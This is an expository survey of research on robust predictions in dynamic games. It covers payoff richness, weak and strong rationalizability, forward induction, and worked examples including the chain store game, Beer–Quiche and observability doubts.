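In a dynamic game each player chooses a *plan*, which specifies a move at each of her decision points. The chain store has two plans for what to do if the rival enters, Fight and Share. For Fight to be strictly dominant, it would have to give the chain store a higher payoff than Share whatever the rival does. But if the rival stays out, the chain store never moves, so both plans lead to the same outcome. Payoffs depend only on the outcome, so changing the numbers in the table can't break this tie.

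### Weaker versions of payoff richness

One way to break the tie is to assume *trembles*, which are small mistakes in carrying out a plan. If the rival enters by mistake at least 1 percent of the time, and fighting gives the chain store a payoff 2 higher than sharing in some state, then Fight is strictly dominant in that state, because its expected payoff is at least 0.02 higher whatever the rival intends. But trembles change the rules of the game, and the analyst has to decide how likely each mistake is.

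Chen (2012), in *A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games*, keeps the rules and weakens the richness condition, requiring only that the game's outcomes could have any payoffs. Chen proves that the structure theorem then holds in every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done, despite ties like the one between Fight and Share. The theorem uses ICR on the *normal form*, which treats the game as a single simultaneous choice of plans. Fight is an ICR action under common knowledge of the payoffs above, because it is a best reply if the chain store is certain the rival will stay out.

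We can find a nearby type that has to fight by giving the chain store a small doubt about its own payoffs. It assigns probability 0.99 to the payoffs in the table and a rival that has to stay out. It assigns the remaining 0.01 to a state in which fighting yields 2 and sharing yields 1, and a rival that has to enter. If the chain store sees the rival enter, it concludes that fighting yields more than sharing, so its only rationalizable plan is Fight. A rival that is certain of the payoffs in the table and certain that it faces this chain store has to stay out. We can repeat these two steps to match more orders of belief.

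This argument works only if the chain store can learn about its own payoffs from the rival's move. Chen assumes that players have no relevant knowledge of the payoffs, and notes that the result depends on this assumption, whereas the static theorem does not. But a chain store might already know from its accounts that a price war loses money.

Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, allows for such knowledge. In a dynamic game, knowledge differs from certainty. A player who is only certain of something gives it probability one at the start but may change her mind after an event she thought impossible, whereas a player who knows it never doubts it.

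Penta also requires plans to be *sequentially rational*, meaning optimal at every decision point they allow play to reach, including those the player didn't expect to reach. *Weak rationalizability*, which Penta calls interim sequential rationalizability, deletes plans in rounds, as ICR does. A plan survives a round if it is sequentially rational for some beliefs that initially agree with the player's type and give positive probability only to the other players' surviving plans. After a surprise, the player can believe anything consistent with what she knows and has seen.

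A chain store that knows the payoffs in the table has to share after any entry, because even a surprise can't make it believe that fighting would give it a higher payoff. A rival that is certain of this enters. If the chain store is only certain of these payoffs, and fighting gives it a higher payoff in another possible state, then Fight and staying out are also weakly rationalizable.

Penta's richness condition replaces strict dominance with *conditional dominance*. For each plan, there must be a state in which following the plan is better than deviating at every decision point it allows play to reach. Fight meets this condition if there is a state where fighting gives the chain store a higher payoff than sharing. Penta proves that the structure theorem and generic uniqueness then hold for weak rationalizability, even though changing a player's beliefs cannot remove what the player knows.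 The prediction that the rival enters is therefore robust if the analyst is right that the chain store knows its own payoffs.

### Repeated games and bargaining

Many economic models have no last period, so theorems about finite games don't cover them. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2013) extend the structure theorem to games in which events far in the future have little effect on payoffs, as when players discount future income. For any rationalizable plan and any finite number of periods, some nearby type has to follow that plan for that many periods.

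However, the players it selects may be astonished by what happens to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The players play it twice. Weinstein and Yildiz construct types close to common knowledge of these payoffs whose only rationalizable plan is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round one and then copying the other player's first move:

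1. Some types are nearly certain that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and defect whatever they observe.
2. Betty gives probability 1 − ε to the dilemma and an opponent who always defects. She gives the remaining ε to payoffs that make cooperation dominant and an opponent who always cooperates. She defects in round one. If her opponent cooperates, she concludes that the payoffs reward cooperation, and cooperates in round two.
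3. Alice gives probability 1 − ε to the dilemma and an opponent like Betty, and has the same small doubt as Betty. By cooperating first, she gets 0 instead of 1 in round one, but Betty then cooperates in round two and Alice can get 3 by defecting. She therefore cooperates first. If her opponent cooperates too, she concludes that cooperation pays and cooperates again. Otherwise she defects.

If Alice meets someone exactly like her, both cooperate twice, although each was almost certain that the other would defect in round one. So the analyst can't assume that either expected a payoff of 2 per round.

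Weinstein and Yildiz avoid this problem for plans that form a Nash equilibrium. They show that some nearby types have to follow the equilibrium plans and are almost certain that the equilibrium outcome will occur. The construction starts from types whose beliefs make the equilibrium plan their only choice. Each later type puts probability close to one on the original payoffs and on opponents from the previous step, and a small probability on those starting beliefs. The equilibrium plan is already a best reply to the likely opponents, so the small probability only has to break ties. Types of this kind exist only for equilibrium plans.

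Weinstein and Yildiz use this result to prove an "unrefinable folk theorem". A combination of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if it is an average of possible one-round payoffs. It is *individually rational* if each player gets more than the others could hold her to. In the prisoner's dilemma, where that level is 1, average payoffs of 1.2 for one player and 2.2 for the other meet both conditions. Ordinary folk theorems show that patient players can get any such payoffs in some equilibrium, and economists usually respond by refining the set of equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any payoffs in the interior of the feasible and individually rational set, if the players are patient enough, there are types arbitrarily close to common knowledge that have only one rationalizable plan and expect almost exactly those payoffs, so no refinement can robustly exclude them.

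Payoff richness allows a state to reward a player for following some peculiar plan over a thousand rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove a version of this theorem without that freedom, in which it is common knowledge that players add up discounted payoffs from the same one-round game, and only the payoffs of that game are uncertain. In this version, the unique plan extends to any chosen date.

The result is more surprising for bargaining, where the usual theory makes a sharp prediction. Two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and each round of delay reduces its value by 10 percent. If the dollar is perfectly divisible, there is only one *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning one whose plans remain best replies after every history. The first proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 53 cents, immediately. Weinstein and Yildiz show that if the number of possible splits is finite, any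 split at any date is the only rationalizable outcome for some nearby types. For example, the first proposer might get 10 cents after ten rejected offers. In the equilibrium that produces this outcome, both players demand the whole dollar and reject every offer before the agreed date. These threats aren't credible if the payoffs are common knowledge, but the nearby types carry them out because an unexpected offer changes what they believe about the payoffs.

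### What a surprising move can reveal

These types interpret surprises as news about payoffs. Game theorists often want a surprising move to reveal what a player intends to do next, which they call *forward induction*. Suppose Ann can take a fallback payment of 2, leaving Bob with 0, or enter a game in which she and Bob choose left or right at the same time:

| After Ann enters | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
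|---|---|---|
| Ann plays left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays right | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Ann enters and plays right, she gets at most 1, which is less than her fallback. So if Ann is rational, she enters only if she plans to play left. If Bob reasons this way, he plays left, and Ann enters to get 3.

Weak rationalizability doesn't require Bob to reason this way. He may be certain at the start that Ann will take the fallback. If she enters, he can conclude that she is irrational, expect her to play right, and play right himself. If Ann expects this, she may prefer the fallback. *Strong rationalizability* rules this out by requiring players to keep believing that the others are rational as long as the others' moves allow it, and to credit them with the most sophisticated reasoning consistent with those moves. Its only prediction here is that Ann enters and both play left.

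A richness condition requires adding a state in which entering and playing right is dominant for Ann. If Bob is surprised to see Ann enter, he can believe that she is rational and that this is the true state, and then play right. He can no longer infer from her entry what she will do next, even if nobody initially gave the new state any probability.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, use this effect to criticize richness assumptions in dynamic games. They prove that if every plan is dominant in some state, strong rationalizability makes the same predictions as rationalizability without forward induction, because every observed move has a rational explanation. A state to which nobody gives any probability, at any order of belief, can change how players interpret an unexpected move in a dynamic game, although it doesn't affect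 what anyone does in a static game.

Forward induction can also fail with much less richness. Suppose Ann's fallback is worth either 2 or 0.5, and only she knows which. If it is worth 0.5, entering and playing right is rational when she expects Bob to play right, although it isn't dominant. Bob can therefore explain her entry without expecting her to play left. This problem doesn't arise if the two possible values are 2 and 2.5, because both exceed the most she could get by playing right. Whether forward induction works depends on which payoffs the players regard as possible, so we need a theory that lets the analyst choose those payoffs.

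### Robust predictions without richness

Wang provides such a theory by separating the *information structure* from the type space. The information structure consists of the states the analyst allows and the partitions described earlier, which fix what each player knows throughout the game. The type space describes only players' initial beliefs, which they can abandon after a surprise.

For finite dynamic games, Wang's conditions are the static ones of Chen, Takahashi and Xiong with the added requirement that payoff types match. The structure theorem holds if and only if every plan that is weakly rationalizable for some type is the only weakly rationalizable plan for some type with the same payoff type. Generic uniqueness holds if and only if each type has at least one weakly rationalizable plan that meets this condition. The payoff types have to match because a small change in beliefs can't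 change what a player knows. For example, if a chain store knows that sharing pays more, we can't use a type that lacks this knowledge to select Fight for the store, even if Fight is that type's only weakly rationalizable plan.

In one of Wang's examples, Ann can opt out, which gives both players 2, or enter a stage in which she and Bob choose left or right without seeing each other's choice. Both get 3 if they match. If they don't, Bob gets 0 and Ann gets ω for playing left or −ω for playing right. Ann knows ω, Bob doesn't, and at the start there is common belief that ω = 0. Opting out, entering to play left and entering to play right are all weakly rationalizable for Ann. The information structure determines which of them small changes in beliefs can select:

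1. If 0 is the only possible value of ω, each player has only one possible hierarchy, so there is nothing to perturb.
2. If ω can be 0 or 4, entering to play left is dominant for Ann when ω = 4. A Bob who is certain of this plays left, and an Ann who knows that ω = 0 but expects to face this Bob also enters and plays left. No other plan can be selected, so the strongest robust prediction is that both play left. Generic uniqueness holds, but the structure theorem fails.
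3. If ω can also be −4, the same argument selects right. An Ann who knows that ω = 0 and thinks Bob is equally likely to be someone who must play left or someone who must play right expects only 1.5 from entering, so she has to opt out. The structure theorem now holds for all three plans, although Penta's richness condition fails because opting out isn't dominant in any state.

The chain store example showed that adding a state in which fighting is profitable can make Fight weakly rationalizable even if everyone is certain of the original payoffs at the start. Wang points out that an analyst who adds states to test a prediction in a dynamic game may therefore change that prediction.

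Wang shows that strong rationalizability is a robust refinement of weak rationalizability for every finite type space, whatever the information structure. It passes the test for robust refinements described earlier because every set of weakly rationalizable plans that occurs arbitrarily close to a type contains a plan that is optimal under some beliefs that respect forward induction. The result is consistent with the structure theorem because strong and weak rationalizability coincide where that theorem holds.

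Assuming more about players' beliefs can sometimes make new paths of play consistent with forward induction. Battigalli and Catonini (2026) prove in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* that this can't happen if the assumptions concern only initial beliefs about types. An analyst who doesn't know the players' belief hierarchies can therefore use strong rationalizability without belief restrictions to find all the paths that forward induction allows.

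### Beer, quiche and private information

Wang applies the theory to the Beer–Quiche game, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. A sender, who is weak with probability ρ and strong otherwise, chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to challenge the sender to a fight. Weak senders prefer quiche and strong ones prefer beer. The sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. The receiver gets 1 for challenging a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

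The usual model makes it common knowledge that only the sender knows whether he is weak. Wang keeps the payoffs fixed but adds states in which the receiver knows too. The sender can't tell whether the receiver knows. At the start there is still common belief that the information is private, but nearby types may have doubts at high orders. These doubts spread as follows:

1. A receiver who knows the sender's strength challenges a weak sender and leaves a strong one alone, whatever they eat.
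2. A sender who is certain of facing such a receiver can't influence her, so he eats what he likes.
3. A receiver who doesn't know the sender's strength, but is certain that the sender thinks she does, infers that beer drinkers are strong and quiche eaters are weak. She challenges only the quiche eaters.
4. A weak sender who expects this gets 2 from beer and 1 from quiche, so he drinks beer. A strong sender drinks beer anyway.

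If ρ is at least 1/2 and both kinds of sender drink beer, the receiver may also have to challenge everyone, and a weak sender who expects a fight in any case eats quiche. But no chain of reasoning leads to a strong sender who has to eat quiche, or to a receiver who has to challenge only beer drinkers. The analyst can therefore exclude these choices without losing robustness:

| Player | Weak rationalizability | Strongest robust prediction if ρ < 1/2 | Strongest robust prediction if ρ ≥ 1/2 |
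|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sender | Beer or quiche | Beer | Beer or quiche |
| Strong sender | Beer or quiche | Beer | Beer |
| Receiver | Any plan except always challenging (ρ < 1/2) or never challenging (ρ > 1/2) | Challenge only after quiche | Challenge only after quiche, or always challenge |

When ρ is below 1/2, Cho and Kreps select this outcome with their *Intuitive Criterion*, which is based on who could gain from an unexpected message. Unlike Wang's, their argument assumes that the players believe in a particular equilibrium. Wang extends the generic uniqueness result to other signalling games without relevant ties, provided that each message is the sender's best choice in some state when everyone knows the state. This condition is weaker than richness, because no message has to be dominant.

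The sharper prediction depends on allowing doubts about privacy and excluding doubts about payoffs. That is reasonable if the receiver might know the sender by reputation and each understands what the other wants. If some strong senders might prefer quiche, the analyst would have to add those payoffs and rederive the prediction.

### When players may see each other's moves

Players can also be unsure about the order of moves and who observes them. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, a paper published in 2022, keep the payoffs of a two-player game common knowledge but allow doubts, at any order of belief, about whether one player sees the other's action before choosing. Their example is this game, with Ann's payoff first:

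| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, every action is rationalizable, and with rich payoffs, small changes in beliefs could select any of them. If Bob sees Ann's choice before he moves, she plays U and he replies with L. Suppose instead that the game is simultaneous and both know this, but Bob thinks Ann believes it is common knowledge that he will see her choice. He expects her to play U, so he plays L. If Ann knows that Bob thinks this, she plays U, and the argument continues to any order of belief. Doubts about whether Ann sees Bob's choice select M and C in the same way. Neither kind of doubt selects D or R, because a player whose choice the other could see would not choose the worst equilibrium.

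If it is common knowledge that Ann doesn't see Bob's choice, perhaps because she moves earlier, only U and L can be selected. She gets the advantage of moving first even if Bob never sees her choice. Penta and Zuazo-Garin point out that standard theory attributes this advantage to being observed and gives no role to timing alone. They cite David Kreps's informal experience with Stanford students, who settled on the first mover's preferred equilibrium in a similar game more than 70 percent of the time. Penta and Zuazo-Garin claim only that the students behaved as if they had followed such a long chain of reasoning.

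Wang shows that partial observation can be enough. Suppose that if Ann moves first, Bob can tell whether she played U but can't distinguish M from D. He still replies to U with L, which gives Ann 4, while she can't get more than 2 from M or D. The argument for U and L can therefore start from this state. Wang proves that the same holds in a class of games as long as the second player can recognize the action that the first would most like to commit to. These are the games without relevant ties in which both players prefer every equilibrium to every non-equilibrium outcome and are indifferent among the non-equilibrium outcomes.

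### Disagreement about which states are possible

All these models assume that the players agree on which states are possible, even if they assign those states different probabilities. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin drop this assumption. They illustrate this with a naval battle of 1597, in which the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels in a strait where the current reverses every few hours. The Japanese commanders didn't consider that the current might turn against them, even after they saw a skilled opponent choose to fight there so badly outnumbered.

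In their model each player has a set of states that she considers possible, a set that she thinks her opponent considers possible, and so on at every order. Unlike initial beliefs, these sets never change during the game. Disagreement about which states are possible can undermine forward induction. In the earlier game, Ann has a fallback worth 2, but Bob might consider only states in which it is worth 4. Since she can get at most 3 by entering, he then can't explain her entry as rational. He may expect her to play either left or right, so he can no longer infer her next move from her entry.

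Bob's mistake in this example is large and simple, but Piermont and Zuazo-Garin construct games in which the disagreements appear only at arbitrarily high orders. Even so, several outcomes in these games are consistent with forward induction, compared with only one under full agreement. In some of these games, a player benefits from making a move that her opponent can't explain. In a model with an agreed list of states, she couldn't rationally pretend to be irrational, because her opponent would find a rational explanation for the move.

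Strong rationalizability is therefore robust to small errors about initial beliefs, as Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also prove, but not to small errors about which states the players consider possible. They show that a version of *backward induction* is robust to both. In this version, players treat an unexpected move as a mistake that reveals nothing about the mover's intentions. The restrictions on players' beliefs apply at every point in the game, whether or not the players could explain how they got there.

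Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove part of a structure theorem for forward induction without assuming rich payoffs. They show that any outcome strong rationalizability allows in a model with an agreed list of states is the only one it allows in some nearby models. The original list needn't be rich, because a player whose list is short may think that her opponent's is longer, or that her opponent thinks hers is. But generic uniqueness fails, since some nearby models have several outcomes that small changes can't remove. They also find that backward induction doesn't always allow such selections, and conjecture that any robust solution concept that does must combine backward and forward induction.
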